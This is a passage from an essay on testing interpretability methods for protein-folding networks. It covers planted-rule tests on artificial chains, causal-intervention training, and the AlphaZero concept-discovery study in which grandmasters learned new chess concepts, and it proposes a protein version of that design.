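Biologists have no name for the bending rule. The researcher trains a small network to predict distances in these chains and gives it to colleagues who don't know the rules. The colleagues train an autoencoder and label its components with a vocabulary that includes "coil" and "paired stretch" but has no term for the bend. She then counts how many rules they recover and how many of their labels are wrong. If the methods work well, the bend should appear in repeated runs as an unlabelled component. If the vocabulary biases the results, the colleagues may label the bend "coil" or miss it.

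She should also train networks on chains that lack the pairing rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that her colleagues report a pairing component in 19 of 20 networks trained with the rule and in 8 of 20 trained without it. Starting from even odds, such a report would raise the probability that the network had learned pairing to only

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 70%

A network trained on data that follow a rule may not represent that rule as a variable, since it may have found another way to predict the distances. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a training method that addresses this problem. The method makes interchange interventions on the network and rewards the outputs that a chosen causal model would give, which pushes the network to represent the planted variable in a known place.

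Outside biology, researchers have checked these methods on tasks with known solutions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* tested its search on two tasks with obvious algorithms, including one that a simple network solved perfectly. None of the protein studies discussed so far includes a planted-feature test. Good results on artificial chains would only partly carry over to ESMFold, because a small network with three rules has far fewer features to pack into its activations. Poor results would be more informative, since a method that fails on three known rules is unlikely to do better on real proteins.

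### Teaching people an unfamiliar concept

Chess provides the best example of a search for concepts that people lack. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the activations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. But that method fits a direction to labelled examples, and Freiesleben notes that researchers can't find a non-human concept this way because somebody would have to supply the examples.

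In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used AlphaZero's move choices instead of labels. They selected positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and others it rejected, then looked for a sparse direction in the activations along which positions in the chosen line scored higher than those in the rejected lines.

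Many of these directions could have been familiar ideas or peculiar to one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. This requirement removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then trained the earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved more than a copy that had trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
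- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%.

Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters. Schut and colleagues did not judge novelty from verbal descriptions, because any description uses existing words and so makes a concept sound familiar.

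Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster had moved it straight away. The advanced pawn makes a later queen sacrifice work.

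| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because a total gain of 11 puzzles spread over the concepts in this way gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement could still be real, but it is less certain than the reported error implies.

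Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the players may just have learned to look for more unusual moves. The experiment with earlier versions of AlphaZero controlled for this kind of general learning by training on random positions, but the study with grandmasters had no such control.

A protein version would need a replacement for each part of this design. Folding networks have no search that accepts one line of play and rejects another, but AlphaFold2 ranks candidate structures. Researchers could look for directions in its activations that separate high-ranked structures from low-ranked ones. An early checkpoint of OpenFold could be the student. To test for novelty, researchers could keep only components that reappear in repeated runs and that none of the listed descriptions predicts well.

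Nobody can predict a fold by eye, so the human task would have to be smaller. Biologists could study proteins with the component's active residues marked, then choose among four candidate shapes for a loop in a new protein, so that guessing would be right 25% of the time. The right answer would come from an experimental structure, whereas in the chess study the correct move was the one AlphaZero played. A control group would study proteins with random residues marked. If the control group got 25% of answers right and the other group got 47%, it would take about 75 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or more if one person's answers tend to be alike.

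Hunklinger and Ferruz list "Teacher" among five possible roles for explanation methods in protein design, but find that only "Evaluator", checking what a model has learned, is widely adopted. If an experiment succeeded in teaching biologists a new concept from a network, it would also change which features count as human. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so the biologists would have to explain the concept to colleagues as well as apply it.
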